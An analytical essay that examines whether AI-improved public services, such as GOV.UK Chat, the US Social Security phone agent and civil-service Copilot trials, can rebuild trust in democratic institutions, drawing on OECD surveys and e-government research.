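# Whether AI-improved public services can rebuild trust in democratic institutions

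## The claim that AI can restore trust, and the steps it depends on

Political trust is people's confidence in the institutions that govern them, such as a parliament, a court or a tax office. Political scientists have measured it in surveys for more than half a century, and public managers have long hoped to raise it by running better services. Civil servants now use AI to transcribe interviews, sort replies to public consultations and help decide which patients a specialist should see first. Some ministers and heads of AI companies argue that the gains in speed and accuracy will repair trust in government, and perhaps in democracy.

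The argument depends on several claims. A passport that arrives a week early improves its owner's opinion of parliament only if the owner notices, thinks the state deserves the credit, and extends that good opinion from the passport office to politicians who had no visible part in it.

### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

In a speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference on 23 October 2025, David Lammy, Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, said that "AI can help to rebuild trust in the state and in our politics". He argued that it would do this by giving people the shorter waits, fewer mistakes, lower costs and better results they want. He said parts of the British bureaucracy had become bloated, expensive and unproductive, and so too often failed the people who depend on them.

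The evidence in Lammy's speech is about staff. His main example was Justice Transcribe, which records and writes up probation officers' conversations with offenders. Eighty percent of the officers surveyed said it improved their engagement with offenders, and the Ministry of Justice was about to give it to a thousand more officers. Lammy also estimated that AI could save the ministry around 240,000 days of administrative work a year, about the working time of a thousand people. These gains may be real, but he offered no evidence that they had raised anyone's trust. Probation is also an unlikely place to find such an effect, since it serves offenders and most voters never see a probation meeting.

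A year earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument about the United States. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined an AI that would get people everything the law entitles them to, from health benefits to social security, and help them comply with confusing rules. He expected this to strengthen respect for democratic governance because "poorly implemented services are currently a major driver of cynicism about government".

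The footnote to that sentence, number 27, cites no source. In it, Amodei writes that the average person who thinks of public institutions "probably" thinks of the DMV (the state offices that issue driving licences), the IRS (the federal tax agency) or Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people), and that making those experiences better "seems like a powerful way to combat undue cynicism". The support for "major driver" is therefore a guess about what comes to mind and an inference from that guess. Amodei does qualify the idea. The same part of the essay describes these proposals as somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by its nature.

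The guess in the footnote is still worth taking seriously because it suggests how better services could raise trust. If people judge government as a whole by the licence office, then a better licence office should improve their opinion of government.

This reasoning predates the current AI boom. In the mid-2000s, Canadian public managers adapted a model of private firms into the "public sector service value chain", in which committed staff give better service, better service satisfies clients, and satisfied clients trust their government more. A few years later, an article in Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public managers, reported that several Canadian jurisdictions had worked together to confirm both links. Lammy's figures about probation officers relate to the staff part of that chain.

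### Trust, satisfaction and support

Citrin and Stoker's review of research on political trust summarises trust as "A trusts B to do X". Trust is therefore in someone or something, and for a particular purpose. A person can trust the tax office to calculate a bill correctly but not to keep their data safe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs the largest regular survey on the subject. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) similarly defines trust as a person's belief that another person or an institution will act consistently with their expectation of positive behaviour.

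Trustworthiness is a property of B. The tax office is trustworthy if it really is competent and honest, whatever A believes. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects one claim in ten and nobody has checked. Claimants may trust it. An auditor then exposes the errors, the office fixes them, and newspapers cover the scandal. The office is now more trustworthy, but people trust it less. Conversely, an office that adds a polite chatbot but makes as many mistakes as before could gain trust it has not earned. Amodei's phrase "undue cynicism" depends on this distinction, since cynicism is undue when trust falls short of what the institution deserves.

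Satisfaction is narrower than trust, because it is a user's rating of a service or of one encounter with it. A driver who loses an appeal against a parking fine may be dissatisfied but still trust the tribunal to hear the next case fairly. A builder who gets a permit in two days may be pleased with the speed and also suspect that the office does favours.

The political scientist David Easton also distinguished between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is approval of particular outputs or office-holders, such as a budget or a minister. Diffuse support is a lasting attachment to the political system that does not depend on each output. Suppose a woman's passport arrives in four days. She rates the passport office 9 out of 10 and gives the responsible minister some credit, but she thinks parliament serves its own members and would not much mind if someone closed it. She has some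 specific support and hardly any diffuse support. Her neighbour despises the Prime Minister and every law passed this year, yet accepts the election result and would march to defend parliament. The neighbour has diffuse support but hardly any specific support.

Easton returned to the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), after the Watergate scandal. In a note, he asks whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or another to distrust of all presidents. He remarks that this small change in wording reflects a change in attitude that can be traumatic for a political system. Lammy's phrase "trust in the state and in our politics" has the same ambiguity. It could mean approval of a government that has cut the queues, or it could make the much larger promise of a renewed attachment to democratic institutions that outlives the government.

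Easton thought of diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that good experiences fill slowly and that protects the system when particular governments disappoint. If so, gains in specific support should come first and gains in diffuse support should follow. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) tested this with a German panel that questioned the same people in 29 waves between October 2016 and October 2024. Its eight indicators range from satisfaction with the chancellor, the most specific, to opposition to dictatorship, the most diffuse.

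Specific support fluctuated more than diffuse support, as Easton expected, but Menzner and Schweizer found only weak evidence that diffuse support acts as a protective reservoir. They found no evidence that changes in specific support systematically came before changes in diffuse support. A change in almost any of the eight indicators tended to predict later changes in the others in the same direction, and all eight fitted a single underlying scale better than two separate ones.

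The result offers mixed support for the claim about AI. The study did not find the orderly sequence Easton described, in which approval gradually builds attachment to democracy, so a gain in approval cannot be relied on to strengthen that attachment over time. But the attitudes do move together, so a gain in one may lead to gains in others. The study covers only one country, and its most specific indicator is satisfaction with the chancellor, which is a political judgement and quite different from a rating of a passport office.

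### How surveys measure trust, and the levels in late 2025

The OECD asks survey respondents to rate their trust in the national government from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and repeats the question for parliament, the courts, the police and others. It counts scores of 0 to 4 as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. The figure in a headline such as "40% trust their government" is the share who answered 6 or more.

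The cut-off affects whether an improvement shows up in the headline share. If five out of ten respondents raise their score for the government from 5 to 6, the average rises by half a point and the headline share, which counts scores of 6 or more, rises by 50 percentage points. If five respondents move from 1 to 5 instead, the average rises by two points but the headline share does not change. A service reform could therefore raise trust among the most hostile citizens without changing the figure that ministers quote.

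For the latest round, the OECD surveyed adults in 33 member countries, mostly between September and November 2025. In most countries, the polling company Ipsos recruited respondents online to fill quotas instead of drawing people at random. The OECD average gives every country the same weight, regardless of population.

| Institution | OECD average, share answering 6 to 10 | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
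| Police | 63% | 52% |
| Courts and judicial system | 54% | 55% |
| National civil service | 46% | 39% |
| Local government | 46% | 39% |
| National government | 40% | 33% |
| National parliament | 37% | 30% |
| Political parties | 26% | 24% |

The OECD's text gives 45% for the civil service, while its country table gives 46%. Across the OECD, 43% of people have low or no trust in their national government, more than have high or moderately high trust. Trust in parliaments has stayed low but fairly stable since 2021, according to the OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026). The British figures cover Starmer's time in office. Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister, according to Gulf News' *Who is who in Burnham's new cabinet* (2026).

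The police and courts rank highest in the table. Like the civil service, they are implementing institutions, which carry out laws and policies. Representative institutions, meaning governments, parliaments and parties, rank lowest. Police officers, clerks and caseworkers deliver most of the services that AI might improve, and people already trust them more than they trust politicians. The trust deficit that Lammy wants to repair is mostly in representative institutions. The OECD describes this pattern as expected in a democracy and a possible sign of "skeptical trust" rather than a failure, since people argue about parties and parliaments in a way that they do not argue about the police.

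People are also quite happy with the services themselves. The OECD asks how satisfied they are, again from 0 to 10, with the quality of administrative services such as applying for an ID, registering a birth or claiming benefits. Among those who had used one in the past twelve months, 68% answered 6 or more (the same chapter's key findings give 65%), about 28 points above the share who trust the national government. When the OECD (2026) published the results, its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, said that people trust the services they count on but "don't feel heard".

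These numbers fit poorly with Amodei's guess about the DMV. If people judged all of government by its service counters, their trust in the government and in the civil service should be close. In France, 51% trust the civil service and 22% trust the national government. In the United Kingdom, trust in parliament rose from 24% to 30% between 2023 and 2025, while trust in the civil service fell from 45% to 39%. An election and a change of government during that period probably explain more of the rise than anything that happened at a service counter. Many people seem to judge services and politics separately, though their view of one may still affect their view of the other.

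### The chain from a better service to trust in politics

Put in order, the claim needs five things to happen.

1. **The service improves.** AI shortens a wait, prevents an error or turns an official letter into something readable. Time saved for staff counts only if it reaches the public in some such form.
2. **Users are more satisfied.** They have to notice. A claimant who hears back in ten days instead of twelve may feel no difference, and one who expected an answer in an hour may be annoyed by both.
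3. **They credit the state.** A user might instead thank the company that built the app, a helpful clerk, or their own persistence.
4. **The credit spreads.** Political scientists call this spillover: a change in trust in one institution carries over to another, in this case from the agency to the government and parliament. The OECD's own regressions find only a slight link between satisfaction with administrative services and trust in the national government.
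5. **The change lasts.** Good opinions have to survive the next scandal and the next price rise, and people get used to better service.

Lammy's figures are relevant to whether the service improves, and Amodei's footnote is a conjecture about the spread. Neither offers evidence about who gets the credit or how long a gain lasts.

Even if every step works, each may carry through only part of the previous step's effect, and those fractions multiply. As an invented example, suppose AI improves a benefits service so much that a user who noticed all of the improvement would raise their rating by 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale.

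| Step | Share passed on (invented) | Gain left, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service improves | | 2.00 |
| Users are more satisfied | one half | 1.00 |
| They credit the agency | one half | 0.50 |
| The credit reaches the national government | three tenths | 0.15 |
| The gain lasts two years | one half | 0.075 |

None of these shares is especially pessimistic, yet the user's trust in the government rises by only 0.075 points. If 40% of adults use the service and the others never hear about it, the average gain across all adults is 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03 points.

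In the OECD survey, 15% of people score their national government at exactly 5. A rise of one full point would move all of them to 6, which counts as trust. A rise of 0.03 would move roughly 3% of them, which adds 0.45 percentage points and takes trust in the government from 40% to about 40.5%. That change is too small for a random poll of 2,000 people to detect, since its margin of error is about 2 points either way.

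Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and if any share is zero, so is the result. Making the service twice as good therefore has the same effect as doubling the share of credit that reaches the government, but a minister can buy only the better service.

For the optimists to be right, the gains from many services would have to add up. Lammy spoke of putting AI into every service. By the same arithmetic, if ten services improved as much as the invented one and their effects added up, the average gain would be 0.3 points and the headline share would rise by about 4.5 percentage points. That is a little more than the rise in British trust in the national government between 2023 and 2025, from 29% to 33%. But the effects may not add up, because the tenth good experience may do much less for a person's opinion of the government than the first.

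## What AI changes in a public service, and whether users are more satisfied

People who use public services don't see most of the AI in government offices. Someone who asks a chatbot about childcare uses the software directly, but a patient whose skin lesion is sorted by an AI device sees only the date of a hospital appointment. Someone on probation whose officer uses AI to write up notes may notice more eye contact, or nothing at all. Any of these changes could leave people more satisfied, but evaluators have studied them in very different ways. Some timed how long callers spent on hold, while many more asked civil servants how much time they thought they had saved.

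### Assistants that answer questions

GOV.UK, the British government's website, has about 80,000 pages of guidance. GOV.UK Chat lets people ask questions such as "How can I apply for free childcare?" instead of searching those pages. The software finds the relevant pages, and a language model (Claude, made by Amodei's company, Anthropic) uses them to write a short answer, with links so the user can check it. If a question is ambiguous, the software asks the user to clarify it. If the published guidance doesn't cover the question, the user gets no answer. The software has no access to personal records, so it can explain the rules on tax refunds but can't tell users whether their refund is on its way.

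The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots run by the team that built the chatbot. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people had access to it in the GOV.UK app for four weeks. The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, taking an average of 10.7 seconds. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate reply.

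In a follow-up survey answered by 45 app users, 33 (73%) found Chat useful and 29 (64%) were satisfied. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The team also ran 99 usability tests with timed tasks, but its summary gives no times for the same tasks on the ordinary website, so the claim that Chat saves people time depends on what users told the researchers. Some said it had saved them a phone call.

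About 7,800 people asked 15,000 questions between the unpublicised release in the app on 26 March 2026 and the official launch in May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those users were roughly one in 9,000 British residents.

There is good reason to expect such an assistant to help. The public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for what people go through when they deal with the state, and divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to claim it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees, journeys and waiting. Psychological costs include the stress of the process and the stigma of asking for help.

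For a new parent who wants help with childcare fees, GOV.UK Chat cuts the learning cost, because the parent no longer has to guess which page applies. It may also cut some of the psychological cost, since users told researchers they valued "a clear starting point without feeling overwhelmed". The compliance cost stays the same, as the parent still fills in the same form and waits for the same decision. Users are also supposed to check answers against the original guidance, which adds a small task. The team is experimenting with AI that would complete tasks on the user's behalf, which would reduce compliance costs too.

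The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) cites a survey across 27 countries in which 46% of people said they would know how to apply for public services or benefits, but only 28% expected the process to be simple and quick.

If the burden falls, more people entitled to a benefit should claim it. Higher take-up is one of the most valuable gains an assistant could produce, but the GOV.UK pilots measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust instead. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) applies the same framework to AI help for people applying to SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. Asked in a parliamentary question in March 2026 about the effect of a separate GOV.UK assistant on satisfaction, call-centre volumes and accuracy, the minister Ian Murray replied that evaluation would follow the pilot (Parallel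 Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

### The US Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has made an AI agent available to far more people. Callers to its national number can now ask a question aloud, and a chatbot responds from a set of answers to 74 common questions. They can also ask for an employee, and the system offers to call them back if the expected wait is longer than five minutes.

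The agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) checked the phone figures for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled about 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before.

| Measure | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
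| Average time on hold, for callers who stayed on the line | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |
| Employees answering calls | 4,672 | 4,518 | 4,899 |

The agency's advertised figure, in the top row, is far lower than the wait most people experience because it counts anyone who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. Over the year, 23.8 million callers got a callback and 9.3 million stayed on the line. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) put the average hold for those who stayed on the line at 59 minutes, compared with the advertised average of 15.9. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting on hold, but it is still a wait. Including the average callback wait of 109 minutes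 gives (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1, or about 95 minutes for each caller who reached an employee.

Even so, the service improved on all these measures. Comparing with January overstates the improvement, because a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries had just set off a surge of calls. But from October, before the surge, to September, after it, hold times still fell by about 63% and callback times by about 43%. This is the best-measured gain for the public in any of the deployments covered here.

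How much of it came from AI is harder to establish. By June 2025 the agency had 13% fewer people on the phones than in October and served about 5% more callers, but the average hold had risen to 64.5 minutes. In July it began assigning about a thousand field-office employees to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes within the month. Automation probably helped a shrinking staff handle more calls, and the extra people probably then cut the wait. The auditors credit both the new phone platform and the staffing changes, but they did not examine what happened in the field offices that lent the staff.

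It is also unclear how callers who spoke only to the machine felt about it. Only callers who reach an employee can take a survey afterwards, and 87% of those who answered the relevant question said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes one caller, John McGing, who wanted to know how to prevent an overpayment that the government might later claw back. The bot kept repeating answers to generic questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. If he had given up after one of those answers, the agency might well have recorded his call as handled.

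The agency's latest figures are better still. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives the agency's reported average speed of answer for the year as 5.6 minutes, with call routing and voice recognition handling 40% of calls. The agency also reports that waits in field offices fell by more than 30% from fiscal year 2024, which eases the worry about the borrowed staff. But a lawyer or advocate in Vermont, a respondent in *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), wrote that although waits may be falling, "callers are not getting help once they get through". Shorter waits improve the agency's statistics, but callers may still be worse off if the answers they get don't solve their problems.

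### Systems that sort or decide cases

In *Harness the power of AI for the public good*, the UK government promises that its AI tools will reduce waiting times and make decisions more accurate. Software can do this by reading applications as they arrive, approving the simple ones, and sending the doubtful ones to a person. The applicant would notice that the letter came sooner, or that the award was correct when it might otherwise have been wrong.

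There is little evidence that citizens have gained from such systems. Lammy praised DERM, an AI device that analyses skin lesions to sort patients with suspected cancer, for "potentially" freeing up hospital capacity, but gave no waiting times. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation study. The US Social Security Administration does report that initial disability claims now take 40 days less than in fiscal year 2024, a cut of 17%. But it credits a whole "digital-first strategy", so AI's contribution is unknown. The figures imply that the wait fell from about 235 days to about 195. Claimants who don't know that the wait used to be longer are unlikely to be impressed by six and a half months.

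Sorting can also add to the burden. In spring 2025 the same agency began automatically checking changes to the bank accounts that receive benefits, and required people whose changes looked unusual to prove their identity in person. KFF Health News described a woman in Texas whose payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number. She borrowed money from her family and travelled 30 minutes to an office to fix the problem. The agency estimated that the check would affect about 5.8 million beneficiaries and cost nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time.

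This woman's case points to a general problem with the claim that AI-improved services can rebuild trust. When a sorting system works, the people it passes notice nothing and those it protects from fraud may never learn of it, but anyone it fails knows at once. A system could therefore be right in 99 cases out of 100 and still leave one user furious and almost none satisfied.

### Tools that save staff time

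Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Civil servants use it mainly to summarise meetings and documents and to draft emails. Citizens might notice the minutes saved through quicker decisions or longer conversations at a Jobcentre.

Three British evaluations cover trials that began in autumn 2024: the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered twelve organisations; the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026); and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

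| Evaluation | Licences | Evidence | Time saved, as users estimated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | 7,115 survey responses, no comparison group | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 1,716 users compared with 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Week-long diaries from 32% of users, plus 11 people observed at work | 1.3 hours per drafted document, 0.2 hours per email |

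The work and pensions study has the strongest design, because it compares users with similar colleagues who had no licence. Its acknowledged weaknesses are that staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, nobody measured their work beforehand, and all the figures are self-reported. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to ask for the tool and to rate it well. Its lower estimate, 19 minutes against 26, may reflect the comparison group, though the two surveys also asked about time differently.

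The business and trade evaluators took more care over what counts as a saving. They counted time as lost if someone threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was there. This correction turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours per image-generation task into a loss of half an hour. They also watched a handful of people work. Those with Copilot summarised a report in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for those without, and did it better. But the Copilot users took longer over a data analysis in Excel and did it worse.

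The same evaluation is often quoted as finding that Copilot brought no clear gain in productivity. It found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised output, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any change. But the evaluators say that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against a gain, though it also shows how little evidence there is for one. Some users spent the time they saved on policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

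The work and pensions trial gave licences only to head-office staff, not to Jobcentre staff. Participants reported using the time they saved for project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. These may be good uses of the time, but a jobseeker would not notice them.

Justice Transcribe, the probation tool in Lammy's speech, is closer to the public because officers use it in meetings with offenders. The Ministry of Justice reported that note-taking time fell by 75% in an early pilot. The August edition of the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that the tool had summarised more than 1.2 million meetings by 29 July 2026. The ministry assumed a saving of ten minutes per meeting and estimated a total of about 200,000 hours, which it calls "an illustrative estimate only".

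The Ministry of Justice's June edition contains a forecast of 450,000 hours saved a year, again from modelling. At 7.5 hours a day that is 60,000 days, a quarter of the 240,000 days that Lammy expected AI to save across the whole ministry. The June edition also gives an average staff rating of 4.7 out of 5, from 63,000 voluntary reviews in the app. Neither edition reports what people on probation thought of their meetings, or whether officers saw them for longer.

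A more promising test would follow staff who deal with claimants. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of queues in the SNAP programme, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Claimants can notice the improvement when caseworkers give the right answer more often, whether or not it saves time.

### What makes people satisfied with a service

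An OECD survey helps show which improvements users would care about if AI does make a service better. The OECD asked people who had used an administrative service in the past year whether they were satisfied with each part of it. It then estimated how strongly satisfaction with each part was associated with overall satisfaction, holding constant satisfaction with the other parts, people's backgrounds, their country and whether they supported the government.

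People who were satisfied with how quickly they got the service were 11 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with administrative services in general, the largest difference for any factor. The difference was 10 points for ease of access, 8 for ease of using the digital service, where there was one, and 6 or 7 for each of the other factors, including the courtesy and competence of staff. The pattern was the same in 2023, which suggests it is fairly stable.

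This is encouraging for those who hope AI will win people over, since speed and ease are what it can most plausibly improve. But the gains would be modest. In 2025, 67% of recent users were satisfied with speed. If AI raised that to 77% in every country, and the OECD's association were entirely causal, overall satisfaction would rise by a tenth of 11 points, or 1.1 percentage points. If AI also raised satisfaction with ease of access and with digital services by ten points each, the combined gain would be just under 3 points.

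The OECD's model explains only about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction. Some of the rest may depend on why people needed the service. In a separate OECD survey of ten EU countries in 2024, 72% of users were satisfied with the services they needed around a major life event, but in one of those countries the share ranged from 56% among people who had lost a loved one to 90% among people who had retired. A chatbot can reduce the paperwork after a death, but it can't change the event that made the paperwork necessary.

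The OECD also warns that faster service might raise people's expectations, leaving the share who are satisfied with speed unchanged.

### What happens when expectations catch up

Researchers on public services borrowed a model from marketing that makes this warning precise. They call it the expectation-disconfirmation model, and in a simple form it reads:

S = a + bP + c(P − E)

S is satisfaction, P is how well the user thinks the service performed, and E is how well they expected it to perform. The constant a sets the general level of satisfaction. The weight b measures how much performance itself affects satisfaction, and c measures how much satisfaction rises when the service exceeds expectations or falls when it doesn't meet them.

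To illustrate how the parts fit together, suppose a benefits office answers claims slowly and everything is scored from 0 to 10. In this example, the weights are invented, with a set to 3 and b and c both set to 0.5.

| Stage | P | E | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 6 | 6 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| AI speeds up claims and users are surprised | 8 | 6 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |
| Users have come to expect the new speed | 8 | 8 | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
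| The system breaks and the old speed returns | 6 | 8 | 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 |

The improvement raises satisfaction by 2 points at first. Half of that gain disappears once users take the improvement for granted, even though the office is just as fast. If the office then slips back to its old speed, satisfaction falls to 5, which is lower than before the improvement. A minister who promises dramatic change in advance also reduces the gain. If people expect a 9 and get an 8, satisfaction settles at 6.5.

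An improvement in performance raises satisfaction by (b + c) times its size at first and by b times its size in the long run, so the share that fades is c ÷ (b + c). The whole gain would eventually fade if b were zero, because people would then care only about surprises, and none of it would fade if c were zero. AI's long-run effect on satisfaction therefore depends on b, which most studies cannot isolate.

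Rearranging the formula to S = a + (b + c)P − cE makes the reason clearer. If an experiment improves a service and surveys users immediately, P changes but E does not, so the experiment measures b + c. The GOV.UK Chat team ran a similar test, showing 144 people answers at four speeds and in three formats. People were more satisfied when answers came faster. This is good evidence that users notice speed, but they rated the answers before they could get used to it, so the increase in satisfaction could be mostly surprise.

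*Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) raises the same problem. It tested AI help with messages between citizens and civil servants in five kinds of exchange, and it explains the results with a close relative of this model. Citizens were more satisfied with the content of replies in all five, and they also reported feeling more heard and trusting government more. These results support the optimists more directly than anything in the Copilot trials, because they concern citizens and include trust. But people are likely to be most pleased by a clear, polite reply the first time they get one from an office whose replies are usually neither.

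To separate b from c, an experimenter has to change expectations as well. She could tell half the participants that a service usually takes two days and the other half that it takes two weeks, then give everyone the same reply after five days. Any difference in satisfaction would come from expectations, provided that expectations don't also change how people perceive the service. With the invented weights above, people whose expectations were 2 points higher would be 1 point less satisfied.

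Differences between countries in the OECD data seem to fit the model. In Japan and Korea, people who had recently used an administrative service were more than ten percentage points more likely than others to trust the government and the civil service, to expect fair treatment and clear information, and to think officials would refuse a bribe. In Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway, there was no substantial difference between the two groups. The OECD interprets this to mean that people in Japan and Korea expect worse service than they get, while in the other five countries the service roughly matches its reputation. Users and non-users may also differ in other ways. If this interpretation is right, AI would raise satisfaction most where people expect little, and least in countries that already run their services well.

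GOV.UK Chat may be an early case of users' expectations catching up with improvements in a service. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the team invited 1,000 users to the first pilot. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. In the 2026 results, after the large rise in accuracy, the figures were 73% and 64%. The share of British adults who use AI tools had risen from 31% to 54% in a year, according to Ofcom figures cited by the Government Digital Service. More of Chat's users now have a commercial assistant to compare it with, and an answer that would have seemed remarkable in 2023 may seem ordinary. But the two pilots drew on different people, and the later survey had only 45 responses, too few to detect a ten-point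 rise or fall in satisfaction.

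## What two decades of e-government studies found

From the late 1990s, governments moved guidance, forms and tax returns online, and many officials and academics thought this might reverse a long decline in trust. E-government is the closest precedent for the claim about AI because it was also meant to shorten waits and reduce paperwork, and researchers have had more than twenty years to study its effects.

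Much e-government research examines whether trust makes people use online services. Hooda, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying the Role of E-Government Trust in E-Government Success Models*, pooled earlier studies to add trust in e-government to a standard model of why information systems succeed. The older model covered user satisfaction and the quality of the information, system and service. This research can help an agency that wants more people to file online, but it addresses the reverse of the claim about AI, which is that better services lead to trust.

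A 2026 systematic review of 49 studies published between 2004 and 2024 found that satisfaction is the central link between e-government and trust. Most of the studies are cross-sectional, meaning they questioned each person once, and hardly any followed the same people over time or ran an experiment. A one-off survey can show that satisfied users trust government more, but not whether the service increased their trust or whether people who already trusted government rated the service more highly.

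If the forty-nine cross-sectional surveys all agreed, the correlation would be very certain, but its cause would be as doubtful as it would be with one survey. They don't all agree, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of e-government use and trust.

### Early American surveys

In an early American study, Welch and Hinnant (2003) separated two things that people might want from a government website. Transparency is being able to see information about what the government does, and interactivity is being able to ask or do something and get a response. The study used survey data from the Council for Excellence in Government, a non-profit.

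People who used the internet more were more satisfied with transparency and less satisfied with interactivity. Satisfaction with either went with higher trust in government. Internet use was therefore linked to higher trust through transparency and lower trust through interactivity, and the two can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers on a 0 to 10 scale, that heavy internet users are 0.4 points more satisfied than light users with transparency and 0.3 points less satisfied with interactivity, and that each point of satisfaction of either kind goes with 0.2 points more trust. Heavy users' trust would then be only (0.4 × 0.2) − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.02 points higher, because their dissatisfaction with a site that couldn't answer them would offset most of the gain from the information the government published.

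Welch and Hinnant concluded that publishing information may not be enough and that agencies should make their sites more interactive. This is one of the better arguments for AI assistants in the older literature. GOV.UK Chat can answer questions that users ask in their own words, which those early websites could not do. But trust was associated with satisfaction with interactivity, and an assistant can be interactive without satisfying its users, as with the American caller whose Social Security chatbot kept repeating generic answers.

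The study's statistical method also matters, because people choose whether to go online. Those who do are likely to be younger and better educated, and both age and education may affect what they think of government. A two-stage model can remove some of this distortion. Researchers typically predict each person's internet use or satisfaction from other facts about them, then relate trust to the prediction instead of to the person's own report. This works only if at least one of those facts is related to trust only through internet use or satisfaction. Education would be a poor choice, since it can change someone's view of government even if they never use a website. Ordinary opinion surveys contain few facts that meet this condition.

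In *Linking citizen satisfaction with e-government and trust in government*, Welch, Hinnant and Moon (2005) examined how internet use, satisfaction with e-government and trust in government are related. The 2026 review identified satisfaction with e-government as the central link.

Tolbert and Mossberger (2006), in *The effects of E-government on trust and confidence in government*, used Pew Research Center survey data and two-stage models, and found a link between trust and the use of a local government's website. They argue that e-government can build "process-based trust", which grows out of repeated dealings, by improving those dealings and making the government seem more responsive. For example, a resident who reports three broken street lights on the town's website and sees workers fix all three has reason to expect them to fix a fourth.

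It makes sense that the link shows up for local government, because residents can see that the town runs both the website and the street lights. A federal taxpayer who gets a quick refund has to make a longer inference to form an opinion of Congress.

But the website's visitors may also differ from their neighbours. *The Participation Divide?* (Goldfinch, Gauld and Herbison, 2009), based on telephone interviews with 438 Australians and 500 New Zealanders, found that people who take part in politics tend to do so in several ways. If Americans are similar, someone who visits the town's website is also more likely than average to go to meetings and write to councillors. Comparing visitors with non-visitors then partly means comparing engaged citizens with indifferent ones, and a two-stage model may not fully correct for this.

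### Confidence in the agency and trust in the government

A survey question about "government" does not distinguish the office that handled a claim from the government as a whole. In *Misplaced Trust?*, Morgeson, VanAmburg and Mithas (2011) asked about both. Their data covered 787 users of US federal services and came from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a long-running survey that the federal government chose in 1999 as its standard measure of citizen satisfaction.

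They analysed the answers with a structural equation model. One of its two parts deals with measurement. Researchers can't observe satisfaction directly, so they ask several questions about it and treat each answer as an imperfect measure. The model counts what the answers have in common as satisfaction, and differences due to each question's wording as error.

The other part is a diagram of arrows between the quantities. The researchers decide where the arrows go. A computer then works out how strong each arrow must be for the whole diagram to reproduce, as closely as possible, the correlations in the data. A simplified version of such a model could be written as three equations:

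Satisfaction = p × Online + other influences

Confidence in the agency = q × Online + r × Satisfaction + other influences

Trust in the federal government = s × Online + t × Satisfaction + other influences

"Online" is 1 for someone who used a digital channel and 0 for someone who didn't. Going online can raise confidence in the agency directly, by q, and indirectly by making people more satisfied, which adds p × r. The total effect on confidence is q + (p × r), and the total effect on trust in the federal government is s + (p × t). Morgeson and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model that includes the factors that lead people to use e-government and their prior expectations.

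One study found that e-government may help raise people's confidence in the future performance of the agency they used. However, e-government did not lead to greater satisfaction with the encounter, and it was not associated with greater trust in the federal government overall.

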